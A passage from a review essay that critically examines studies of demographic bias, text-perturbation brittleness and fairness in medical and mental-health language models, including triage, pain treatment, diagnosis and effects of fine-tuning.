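| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| All small letters | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
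| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Swapping the gender changed the home-care advice by 7.8 points, while the five typing changes altered it by an average of 6.3 points. Each figure has a margin of error of two to three points. For advice about visits, the typing changes averaged 2.0 points, slightly more than the gender swap. Most of the gender swap's effect could therefore come from editing the text at all, rather than from the change of gender. Only the dramatic tone stood out in all three kinds of advice.

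Gourabathina and colleagues similarly describe the disparities as a sign of general brittleness, not a consistent effect of particular changes. Brittleness can still be unfair, because people who write in a second language make more typing errors. If a model gives worse advice in response to those errors, these people get worse advice more often, whatever the model infers about their background.

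The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Overall accuracy on the messages did not change, but wrongful reductions in care increased. For example, a model might wrongly keep 10 of 100 patients at home and wrongly call in another 10. If an alteration changes these numbers to 14 and 6, accuracy stays at 80%, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would not notice that four more patients who need a doctor are not seeing one.

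Under most alterations, the models' advice about visits was less stable for women's messages than for men's, and it changed more often from recommending a visit to not recommending one. When the messages contained extra spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 points higher for women than for men. However, the women and men wrote about different problems, so these differences could come from the kind of problem or from how clearly the patient described it.

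Gourabathina and colleagues also removed all signs of gender and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The quality of a model's advice differed between patients it guessed were women and those it guessed were men. The researchers suggest that perceived gender drives the difference. But even the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time. In the cancer messages, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it guessed were women. It may have guessed gender from the seriousness of the problem, which could produce this pattern even if perceived gender had no effect on its advice.

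Gourabathina and colleagues also gave the same four models a task closer to an exam, which was to diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from MedQA, without answer options. Swapping the patient's gender lowered accuracy by 7.7 points when the model received the whole case at once, and by 7.4 points when it had to question a simulated patient. Writing the text in all capitals lowered accuracy by 8.0 points in both settings. The models' diagnoses were therefore no more stable than their advice, and changing the patient's gender again had about as much effect as changing how the text was typed.

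Multiple-choice questions may hide some of this fragility, since a model can still recognize the right answer in a list even if its reasoning has shifted. That might be one reason the drop after a gender swap is three times as large here as in the Aston audit, although the models and scoring also differ.

Gourabathina and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with random word choice switched off, so that an unaltered message should always get the same answer. They therefore take the baseline rate of changed answers to be 0%, but their table lists it as 24%, so this check on the results is unusable.

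### Social labels in emergency cases

The largest experiment on open decisions, by a team at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, stated the patient's social background outright. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the team took 1,000 emergency department cases, gave each one 32 different backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations from nine models, or about six from each model for each version of a case. According to the trade publication TechTarget, half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and the 32 versions were 31 identities and a control. *Nature Medicine* published the study in April 2025, so its models are from early 2025 or before.

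The recommendations covered triage priority, diagnostic tests, treatment and mental health evaluation. Mount Sinai says the models "occasionally" altered their decisions, but in recognizable patterns. They more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later article that summarizes the study, adds that the models directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. According to the article, the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients at six to seven times the rate for other groups. It also reports that the patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple tests.

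A ratio of six or seven is hard to interpret without the base rate. An increase from 1% to 7% of patients has the same ratio as an increase from 10% to 70%, but the second would affect ten times as many people. Either increase would be hard to justify for patients with identical symptoms.

The models here recommended more urgent and more invasive care for Black patients, whereas medical records show, for example, under-treatment of Black patients' pain. This counts against the idea that models simply copy the inequalities in those records. The income effect does match an existing inequality, since richer patients often have better access to scans. More care isn't always better, because an unnecessary procedure carries risks and a psychiatric referral can distract from a physical illness.

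Some of the labels are also harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a name or an ethnic group. Before discharge, a doctor might reasonably consider that a homeless patient has no home to recover in. The summary article says that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences, but separating a sensible adjustment from a prejudice would require a test with a different correct answer for each label.

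Other studies suggest that bias depends as much on the task as on the model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested the Chinese models Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie on writing teaching cases, diagnosing patients, recommending treatment and assessing patients' needs, and found that the type and size of the bias changed with the task. For instance, Qwen recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower, while Baichuan was the most likely to leave ethnic minorities out of teaching cases.

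*Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare* asked models to choose between ethical principles. Every model changed some of its choices when the patient's description changed, a difference that an accuracy score cannot measure because the questions had no right answers. The share of utilitarian choices (those that favour the greatest total benefit) ranged from 6.7% for "Black Transgender woman (she/her)" to 17.0% for "Billionaires".

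### How both kinds of result can be true

The Aston audit found no significant effect and the studies of open decisions found many, but the results are compatible. Swapping the gender in patients' messages increased wrongful reductions in care by 1.6 to 5.1 points, depending on the decision. The Aston audit would have had roughly a 70% chance of detecting a 5.1-point effect in its own questions, but only about a one in eight chance of detecting a 1.6-point effect.

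The studies also altered different patient details. Ahmed and Sadka changed gender, ethnicity and age, while several of the strongest effects at Mount Sinai involved income, homelessness and sexual or gender minorities. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage that judged changes in priority against what later happened to the patients. Mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use led to harmful changes, but race, language and insurance status did not.

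Results for the same group can depend on how the prompt indicates that group. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group, such as a name or an explicit label, changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. They also cite a preregistered test of hiring, lending and medical triage that used names alone. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Asking the model to rate applicants instead of ranking them changed the results about as much as the names did.

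The same bias can also be expected to affect exam answers less than open decisions, such as whether to order a scan. Exam writers include details that point to one answer, so a strong model is usually nearly certain, and bias then hardly changes its answer, as with the professor-and-nurse biographies. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds, about the size found with those biographies, would lower the probability of a correct exam answer by less than a percentage point but lower the share of patients sent for a scan from 70% to 59%. As models improve, their exam answers could become steadier simply because the models are more certain, while their open decisions remain as easy to influence as before.

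That argument applies to the models that hospitals are more likely to buy. It doesn't explain the Aston result, because high confidence is rarely justified in a model with 43% accuracy. None of the experiments in this section measured log-odds for both exam questions and open decisions in the same models, so the size of the effect in medicine is unknown.

### What a count of positive studies shows

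Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, searched five databases for peer-reviewed studies published between January 2018 and July 2024. They report that 22 of the 24 studies they found identified bias, including 15 of the 16 that examined gender and 10 of the 11 that examined race or ethnicity.

Their own table of results is less one-sided. It lists four studies with no significant or only minimal bias, so 20 of the 24 studies would count as finding bias. Two of those four examined race or ethnicity, so at most 9 of the 11 studies on race can count as finding it.

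Omar and colleagues warn that researchers and journals are less likely to publish negative results. Suppose 100 teams test for bias and 50 find it. If all 50 publish but only five of the other 50 do, 50 of the 55 published studies (91%) will report bias. That is almost the same as the review's 91.7%, even though half of all the tests found no bias. Nobody knows how many studies went unpublished, so the true share could be close to 91.7% or well below it.

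A count of positive studies also counts a study that finds bias in one of twenty outcomes the same as one that finds it in all twenty, even though chance alone would often produce one such result. Omar and colleagues found that 7 of the 24 studies had dealt inadequately or unclearly with other factors that could explain their results.

Many of the tasks in the review's 24 studies were not clinical decisions either. They included recommendation letters, advice to students, pictures of surgeons and the adjectives that Spanish-language models associate with women and men. The newest models were from the GPT-4 generation, and seven studies examined variants of BERT, a much older kind of language model that mainly classifies text. The review shows that researchers have found demographic bias in many models and tasks, but it can't show how likely a particular model is to be biased in a particular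 clinic.

The review's results for GPT-4 are more informative than its total because they divide roughly by whether the model was identifying a condition or emotion, or recommending care. One study found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups, and another found no gender bias in identifying emotions. A third found no significant bias in diagnosis, but GPT-4 recommended urgent care more often for older people, though age can be a good reason for urgency. In a fourth, it recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups. That study also reported bias in diagnosis, so the division is not exact.

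Ahmed and Sadka cite research in which GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above the pass mark of the US medical licensing exam. The difference in imaging still appeared, so a high exam score did not guarantee equal treatment in open-ended decisions, at least in models from 2023.

### Newer models

Pain treatment offers the clearest comparison across model generations because researchers have reused some of the same cases. Young and Matthews recount that GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed significant differences in treatment by race and gender when tested on Q-Pain, a set of cases written by a clinician. A separate team later varied race and sex in 40 real hospital cases and found no effect on the pain ratings or opioid recommendations of GPT-4 and Gemini.

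Young and Matthews' November 2026 study reused 50 of the Q-Pain cases and added six new ones. It tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. The models ranged from 3 billion to several hundred billion parameters. They included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three small commercial models from 2025 that are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

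Each prompt presented the patient as a man or woman from one of four racial groups, including Black and White, either with an explicit label or only through a name. Young and Matthews expected names to reveal a bias that labels would hide, because developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. The names revealed no such bias, and the comparison found no reliable difference anywhere in the panel, so there was almost nothing for exam accuracy to predict. In 237 of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases, the difference in rated pain was reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

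Within single models, a few differences remained significant after a less strict correction, and they favoured Black patients. The results for opioid decisions were less precise than those for pain ratings.

The differences between models were much larger. For the same White male patient, one configuration recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its responses and another in 93%. A hospital's choice of model and settings could therefore affect a patient's treatment far more than the patient's race would. Both configurations pass a fairness test that compares patients within one model, but the percentages don't establish which dose is right.

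Equal treatment in pain cases doesn't carry over to other decisions. In emergency triage, Young and Matthews had earlier found that swapping the patient's gender changed the answers of five proprietary models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. Some of these changes are noise, but the highest rate is well above the largest noise floor that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured (23.7%). Proprietary models usually do well on medical exams, as they did on MedBullets, so the fourfold range among these five suggests that models that do well can still have very different flip rates.

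Two other studies from 2026 had similar results. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with conventional machine learning for emergency triage. The language models coped better with missing data and unfamiliar patient populations, but their triage still differed between combinations of sex and race. In dentistry, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) audited 25,380 assessments by several models and found that a patient's description could shift recommendations even when the model had an X-ray to examine.

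## Mental-health experiments with altered patient details

Psychiatric diagnosis has no laboratory-validated markers, as McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. Clinicians have to interpret ambiguous behaviour such as irritability or social withdrawal, and two competent psychiatrists can reach different conclusions. Many tests also use informal text, often Reddit posts or text messages, labelled by people who did not always have clinical training. A model's accuracy in this field therefore partly measures how well it agrees with particular annotators.

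### An early trade-off claim

Aguirre, Dredze and Resnik (2022), in *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics*, reported that accurate models tend to be less fair. They used 2,607 survey answers about the biggest source of stress in a person's life to predict whether the person had symptoms of depression, as measured by a standard questionnaire. The three versions of BERT they tested were more accurate than simple linear models, which weigh features such as words and topics. But the linear models tended to have more equal error rates across combinations of gender and ethnicity.

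Aguirre and colleagues also note that the linear models were close to random guessing, so the trade-off may be mostly a floor effect. The ranking of the models by fairness was also unstable. The paper's fairness measure is 0 when all groups have the same error rates, and it rises with the largest ratio between groups' error rates. Of the five models listed, the one with the smallest disparity in validation (0.20) had the largest on the test set (1.61). The test set has about 260 answers, or roughly 30 for each combination of gender and ethnicity, so a few answers could change the ranking.

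Black participants mentioned community and religion more than others did, and Asian Americans mentioned scheduling. The largest gap in performance was between two minority groups, Latinx and Asian American participants. Some of that gap may come from differences in how closely each group's stressors relate to depression.

### Ten language models and four small classifiers

In 2024, Wang and colleagues concluded the opposite, that larger models are both more accurate and less biased. They described the writer of each post in 60 ways, such as "a Black female youth", and measured how much a model's error rates varied between descriptions. Mekky and colleagues adapted this mental-health benchmark for HALF.

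The rank correlations in this table are calculated from the published scores for the ten language models. A negative correlation means that models with higher F1 tended to have smaller disparities.

| Dataset | What the model identifies | F1 | Disparity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepEmail | depression in cancer patients' emails | 45–92% | 6–50% | −0.53 |
| SWMH | type of disorder | 24–65% | 11–37% | −0.51 |
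| IRF | interpersonal risk factors | 41–59% | 34–48% | −0.43 |
| SAD | cause of stress | 42–78% | 22–50% | −0.24 |
| MultiWD | aspect of wellness | 62–80% | 25–41% | −0.17 |
| C-SSRS | suicide risk | 21–35% | 17–35% | −0.01 |
| CAMS | cause of distress | 22–49% | 15–26% | +0.45 |
| Dreaddit | stress | 59–76% | 10–50% | +0.63 |

None of these correlations reaches 0.65, the threshold for significance with ten models. Averaging each model's scores over the eight datasets gives a correlation of −0.61, which is close, but this result depends on the weakest and strongest models. The three smallest models, all under 4 billion parameters, had the lowest average F1 and the largest disparities, while GPT-4 had the highest F1 and the smallest disparities. Among the other six models, which have 7 to 13 billion parameters, the correlation reverses to +0.77, though this is not significant with only six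 models.

The results for the smallest models look unreliable. Four of their disparities are exactly 50.0%, which may reflect how the measure handles unusual answers more than how the models treat people. One of these models, Gemma 2B, also has identical scores on CAMS and SAD, probably because of a copying error.

On CAMS, the correlation was −0.51 in HALF's data but is +0.45 in these data, so its sign evidently doesn't depend on the dataset alone. The two studies tested different models and measured fairness differently, one by the change from a neutral prompt and the other by the spread between groups.

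The small classifiers did better than most of the large models. MentalRoBERTa, a BERT-type model with 125 million parameters and extra training on mental-health posts, had a higher F1 than GPT-4 on six of the eight datasets and a smaller disparity on six. The four classifiers of this kind also line up perfectly, with higher average F1 going with smaller average disparity each time:

| Model | Average F1 | Average disparity |
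|---|---|---|
| MentalRoBERTa | 70% | 18% |
| RoBERTa | 68% | 20% |
| MentalBERT | 66% | 22% |
| BERT | 62% | 25% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 66% | 24% |

Training on mental-health text does not fully explain this, because the ordinary RoBERTa also did slightly better than GPT-4 on both averages. A more likely reason is that such classifiers learn each task from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-4 had only instructions. A classifier trained on posts without a description of the writer may also largely ignore such a description when one appears.

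Later evidence does not show a general advantage for specialised models. In the 2025 tests by Lamparth and colleagues described below, language models with extra medical or mental-health training were no more accurate than their general counterparts. MMedS-Llama-3-8B, for example, answered 58% of questions correctly, compared with 65% for the general Llama 3.1 8B. Even in the 2022 study, MentalBERT performed about as well as ordinary BERT and seemed to be the least fair of the three.

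Wang and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy and fairness can change separately. When they gave GPT-4 worked examples and had it reason step by step, its F1 rose on all eight datasets, but its disparity fell on four and rose on the other four. Asking GPT-4 to check its answers for bias lowered its disparity on Dreaddit from 38.2% to 31.6%, while F1 barely changed (78.1% to 78.7%).

Reducing a disparity doesn't necessarily help patients. For *Fairness in AI-Based Mental Health*, Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues (2024) interviewed clinicians about models that assess violence risk or recognise depression in clinical notes. They warn that optimising a fairness measure with little relevance to the task can make a model worse in practice.

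### Questions written by psychiatrists

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) introduces MENTAT, a test of 203 multiple-choice questions that US psychiatrists wrote and checked without help from language models. The questions cover diagnosis (50), treatment (47), monitoring (49), triage (28) and documentation (29). One monitoring question asks what to measure when a patient with ADHD starts taking guanfacine. A triage question asks how a psychiatrist should respond when a patient waves from across the gym.

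Diagnosis, treatment and monitoring questions have one correct answer, but the triage and documentation questions are deliberately ambiguous. For those 57 questions, eight clinicians rated the options from 0 to 100. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons between pairs of options and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a strength β:

probability that an expert prefers option i to option j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(βj − βi))

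For options with strengths of 1 and 0, this is 73%. Lamparth and colleagues adjusted for clinicians who were stricter or separated the options more sharply, then converted the strengths into a preference share for each option. These shares would allow partial credit, but a fair comparison would need the probabilities behind each model's answer, which are unavailable for most closed models. In the main results, a model therefore gets credit only for picking the best answer, and none for a reasonable second choice.

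To test for bias, the researchers asked the models each question about a man, a woman and a non-binary patient, and varied ethnicity and age in a similar way. Averaged across 21 models, accuracy was 10 points higher for men than for women in monitoring and documentation and 8 points higher in triage, but almost equal in diagnosis and treatment. In triage, accuracy was 25 points lower for non-binary patients than for men.

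Lamparth and colleagues show individual models' gaps only in charts, so their tables lack the data for a rank correlation between accuracy and fairness. The tables can still be used to compare all 21 models with the eight from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were usually the most accurate. In this table, the first figure is for all 21 models and the second is for those eight. A gap is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest, in percentage points.

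| Task | Accuracy | Gap by gender | Gap by ethnicity | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 77% → 91% | 4 → not listed | 5 → 5 | 14 → 13 |
| Monitoring | 65% → 79% | 10 → 9 | 16 → 11 | 5 → 3 |
| Treatment | 74% → 92% | 2 → 0 | 11 → 6 | 4 → 0 |
| Triage | 51% → 48% | 25 → 32 | 13 → 15 | 21 → 9 |
| Documentation | 44% → 46% | 14 → 14 | 14 → 28 | 22 → 29 |

Treatment fits the optimistic hypothesis best, since the stronger models made far fewer errors and all three gaps shrank. In diagnosis, accuracy rose almost as much but the gaps hardly changed. In triage and documentation, the stronger models were no more accurate than the rest, and most of their gaps were at least as large. A hospital that chose one of them for its treatment score could not have assumed it would be more accurate or fairer in triage.

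A smaller gap in percentage points can be a larger relative disparity in errors. In monitoring, the error rate across all models was 29% for women and 19% for men, a gap of 10 points. In the stronger models, the rates were 17% and 8%, a gap of 9 points, but the error rate for women was about double that for men, compared with about one and a half times across all models.

The sizes of these gaps are uncertain for several reasons. One is that, when averaging across models, the researchers gave more weight to scores with less statistical uncertainty, and scores near 0% or 100% have the least. In an invented example with 50 questions, one model scores 60% for both sexes and another scores 98% for men and 94% for women. The plain averages are 79% for men and 77% for women, a gap of 2 points. The standard form of this weighting gives 95% and 88%, a gap of almost 8 points.

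The published averages are consistent with such a distortion. In treatment, the models' average scores for all six ethnic groups were between 79% and 90%, above their 74% average in the main test. In documentation, where scores were low, the averages for all six groups were between 24% and 38%, below the main-test average of 44%.

MENTAT treats "Black" and "African American" as separate groups, which provides an accidental check on wording because the two labels largely describe the same people in the United States. Monitoring accuracy was 78% for "Black" patients and 70% for "African American" patients, and treatment accuracy was 90% and 83%. If accuracy can differ by 7 or 8 points between two names for much the same group, a 10-point gap between men and women is weaker evidence of bias against women than its statistical significance suggests.

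### Clear and ambiguous versions of one illness

McCalla and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether accuracy on clear cases predicts fairness on ambiguous ones. They wrote 576 descriptions of patients with unmistakable anorexia nervosa and 576 in which the symptoms could suggest several conditions. An introduction stated the patient's gender, ethnicity, age, wealth, English proficiency and whether they lived in a city. They asked ten models, a basic and an advanced one from each of five families, to name a single diagnosis for each patient.

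On the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost 100% of the time. On the ambiguous ones, their answers varied with the patient's ethnicity:

| Patient's ethnicity | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | not listed |

An audit using only the clear cases would have found ten models accurate and fair. The contrast fits the expectation that demographic details have little effect on nearly certain answers.

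The advanced models were not reliably fairer. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White ones. The odds ratio was smallest in a basic model, Llama 3.1 8B (2.7), and largest in an advanced one, Mistral Large (11.7). Accuracy on the clear cases barely varied between models, so it could not have predicted this range. McCalla and colleagues chose widely used and cheaper models over the strongest available. They did not test GPT-5 or Gemini, and they collected most of the answers in October 2025, so the results may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

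The paper describes Black patients as over six times more likely than White patients to receive a depression diagnosis, but this figure is also an odds ratio. Black patients received the diagnosis two and a half times as often. The ambiguous cases have no answer key either, so the disparity does not show which group the models misdiagnosed. In the one ambiguous case printed in the article, the patient has lost weight and motivation, has withdrawn from other people, and denies being preoccupied with food or weight. Depression seems a reasonable diagnosis there, and the models may have missed it in White patients.

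A further analysis that let the effect of ethnicity differ between men and women makes the result harder to interpret. Black men had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that White men had, so the overall excess among Black patients came entirely from women. White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 attempts, while White men received one about half the time. Ten different models would be unlikely to agree so completely if only the introduction differed. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, but anyone relying on the size of these effects should first check the released cases for other differences between the groups.

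A model's top diagnosis can also stay the same while its ratings of other diagnoses change. In *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, four models rated possible diagnoses for a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) from 1 to 7. When the description included sexual trauma, the average rating for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) rose from about 1 to between 5.1 and 6.0, depending on the model. The rating for OCD stayed above 6, so a test that recorded only the top diagnosis would have shown no change. Unlike most demographic details, trauma is relevant to diagnosing PTSD, so part of the increase may be justified.

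Changing patient details may affect a model's treatment proposals more than its diagnoses. McCalla and colleagues describe an earlier audit of leading models in which psychiatric diagnoses stayed fairly stable when a prompt stated or implied the patient's race, but the quality and safety of the proposed treatment fell.

### Stigma and supportive replies

Many people now discuss their mental health with chatbots, whose replies can be harmful even when they contain no wrong diagnosis. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions from a US survey on stigma. Each question followed a short description of a person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles. Examples included whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person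 and whether the person was likely to be violent.

GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B did so 75% of the time, although neither showed stigma towards people with ordinary troubles. Larger models did not consistently show less stigma, as Llama 3.1 405B showed more than the 70-billion-parameter version and less than the 8-billion one. The researchers checked that the models could recognise the relevance of mental health in the descriptions, so a lack of basic understanding does not explain the answers. They acknowledge that a model's survey answers may not match how it would treat a patient.

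In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues tested replies to ten messages that suggested serious symptoms, such as delusions or suicidal thoughts. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while every model scored below 80%. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did much better than the older Llama 2 70B, but larger models did no better overall than smaller ones of the same generation. The models' replies to mania were almost always appropriate. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time, and no model told a person who believed they were dead that they were alive.

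These experiments compare medical conditions, not demographic groups. *Can AI Relate* (2024), by contrast, examined GPT-4's supportive replies for differences between demographic groups, and concluded that the model can reproduce and amplify harmful biases found in peer support. The bias varied considerably with the prompt's wording, and instructions that took demographics into account reduced it. Because this conclusion concerns only GPT-4, it doesn't show whether more capable models give fairer support.

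*Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (2025) found that four newer models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jamba 1.6, Gemma 3 and Llama 4, still varied in tone between demographic groups and between mental health conditions. Two prompting methods, one based on role-play and one that told the model to reduce bias, lowered the measured bias by 66% to 94%. Both used examples from BBQ, a standard test of social bias, so the improvement may be smaller in real conversations. Still, if instructions can change a model's bias this much, a fairness result for that model may not hold once a company writes its own prompt for a therapy app.

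## What happens when one model is made more accurate

Comparisons between different models cannot isolate the effect of accuracy on fairness, so some researchers have changed one model and scored it before and after. Developers can train the model further on examples of the task (fine-tuning), let it reason before it answers, or change the prompt. In one such test, extra legal training usually narrowed group gaps on FairLex, but the models were small classifiers. HALF instead compared o4-mini with three other closed models.

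### Fine-tuning on triage and pain relief

*mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two decisions from real hospital records: whether an emergency patient needs immediate treatment, and whether an inpatient should receive opioids. Each patient appears in 13 versions, one neutral and 12 that combine four racial groups with "male", "female" or "intersex". Each version is written at three levels of clinical detail, so the 1,293 test patients yield 50,427 prompts. In one case, a 78-year-old had dizziness, a numb left arm and a systolic blood pressure of 185. Qwen recommended immediate treatment when the prompt described a White man, but not when it described a Hispanic woman.

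The mFARM fairness score uses the model's probability of answering "yes", which can move even when the answer does not. It has five parts:

- whether the probabilities for some groups are higher or lower on average
- whether some groups move further from the neutral version than others
- whether the probabilities vary more within some groups
- whether the overall distribution of probabilities differs from the neutral one
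- whether the movement grows as the neutral probability of "yes" rises

Each part's score is 1 minus the average size of the statistically significant differences. The total is the geometric mean of the five scores, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Four scores of 1 and one of 0.36 give a total of 0.82, while an ordinary average would be 0.87.

| Decision and model | Accuracy, before → after | mFARM fairness, before → after |
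|---|---|---|
| Triage, BioLlama | 49% → 74% | 0.85 → 0.88 |
| Triage, Qwen | 63% → 74% | 0.69 → 0.63 |
| Triage, Mistral | 51% → 73% | 0.92 → 0.68 |
| Triage, BioMistral | 51% → 74% | 0.47 → 0.72 |
| Opioids, BioLlama | 51% → 85% | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| Opioids, Qwen | 73% → 87% | 0.67 → 0.77 |
| Opioids, Mistral | 50% → 85% | 0.71 → 0.90 |
| Opioids, BioMistral | 74% → 87% | 0.80 → 0.67 |

Accuracy rose in all eight results, by 11 to 35 points. Fairness rose in four, fell in three and barely changed in one. Larger gains in accuracy tended to come with somewhat better changes in fairness (a rank correlation of 0.5), but with only eight results from four models, the correlation is not statistically significant.

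Adappanavar and colleagues conclude that accuracy and fairness reinforce each other, based partly on a combined score, the harmonic mean of the two, which rose in seven of the eight cases. Mistral's combined triage score rose from 0.66 to 0.70 even though its fairness fell by a quarter, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss. That was the largest fairness loss in the study, but a misprint in one table makes it look minor by giving Mistral's original triage fairness as 0.716. Three other tables give 0.916, which matches the combined score.

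Half of the patients in each test needed a "yes", so a model that gives everyone the same answer is about 50% accurate. In five of the eight cases, the original model was at about that level, and Adappanavar and colleagues confirm that the original models often defaulted to one answer. They warn that such a model can look fair while being useless. Mistral, for example, had the highest triage fairness of all when its accuracy was 51%. Because mFARM uses probabilities, it does give some of these models low fairness scores, such as 0.47 for BioMistral, which had the same accuracy. In the three cases where the original model was of some use, fine-tuning changed fairness by −0.06, +0.10 and −0.13.

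The first two parts of the score measure a difference as the share of patients whose probability goes up minus the share whose probability goes down, ignoring how much each probability changes. If the word "Hispanic" lowered every patient's probability by a hundredth of a percentage point, the difference would count as the largest possible, even though almost no decisions would change. This may explain the odd result that storing the models' parameters at half the usual precision (8 bits instead of 16) raised fairness in all eight cases. Adappanavar and colleagues suggest that the rounding disrupts stereotypes, but it may just turn tiny, consistent shifts into ties.

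Fairness can also change while accuracy stays the same. When the prompt gave only the patient's age and main complaint instead of the full record, Mistral's fairness on opioids fell from 0.71 to 0.17, while its accuracy stayed at 50%. Qwen's fairness fell from 0.67 to 0.23, and its accuracy, as implied by the combined score, also fell, from 73% to about 50%. With little else in the prompt, the demographic words evidently had more influence.

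### Opposite results on different tasks

In an earlier study, *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2024) found that fine-tuning helped fairness on some tasks and hurt it on others. They trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 on at most 5,000 examples per task. The model used hospital notes to predict death within a year and readmission within 90 days, and role-played conversations with a new neighbour or a landlord to distinguish between schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and good health. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the same model prompted to reason step by step, and shows the gaps between Black and White patients in percentage points.

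| Task | Accuracy | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in favourable cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 73% → 68% | 8.3 → 14.3 | 4.2 → 9.4 |
| Readmission | 53% → 48% | 9.3 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 4.9 |
| Neighbour conversation | 33% → 49% | 0 → 4.8 | 0 → 4.5 |
| Landlord conversation | 34% → 41% | 0 → 0.8 | 0 → 2.5 |

A favourable prediction is a prediction of good health, such as a low risk of death. Zhou and colleagues roughly balanced real outcomes across groups when they chose cases, so different outcome rates should not explain the first kind of gap.

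The gaps of zero in the conversation tasks come from a model that diagnosed everyone with schizophrenia. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate but introduced a racial gap, because the model now gave different people different answers. Counting this as a loss of fairness would rank the useless original model above the more accurate one. On readmission, the two gaps moved in opposite directions while accuracy fell below chance. With a few hundred test patients per task, a measured gap can easily be off by four points or more, so only the larger changes deserve much weight.

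Two ways of raising accuracy had opposite effects on the accuracy gap between ethnic groups in a test of 175 MedQA exam questions about patients from particular ethnic groups. Fine-tuning raised LLaMA-3's overall accuracy from 59% to 71%, but the increase was 26 points on questions about Black patients and zero on questions about Hispanic patients. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy grew from 14 points to 34. Letting GPT-4 search the web before answering raised its overall accuracy from 69% to 87% and reduced the gap from 24 points to 2.

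The questions differ between groups, so neither gap proves unequal treatment. Web search may have led GPT-4 to pages written for the exam itself, and in one example it retrieved a page from an exam-preparation site. Web search did not help with the hospital notes, where GPT-4's accuracy on deaths fell from 77% to 67%.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary conversation

A hospital or law firm that adapts an open model usually uses parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Both studies above used it. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested its effects when the training data are harmless and unrelated to demographics. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations in 264 runs, then excluded 29 versions that had failed or no longer conversed coherently.

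The study measured safety as the share of 330 harmful requests that a model handled safely, and fairness with BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. BBQ asks each question in two forms. In the ambiguous form of one question, for example, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths lesson, and the model is asked who is bad at maths. The correct answer is "unknown". The clear form adds that the girl found the lesson too easy and the boy is afraid of failing, so the correct answer is the boy. The bias score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the model's answers, right or wrong, lean towards the stereotype.

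Safety fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not significant. Fairness declined more clearly. Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by at least 13 points in a quarter of the versions, and answers to clear questions became less accurate and more biased. The damage depended mainly on the starting model and the training method. The IA³ method caused no significant loss of fairness, while methods that add trainable text-like inputs to the prompt did the most harm.

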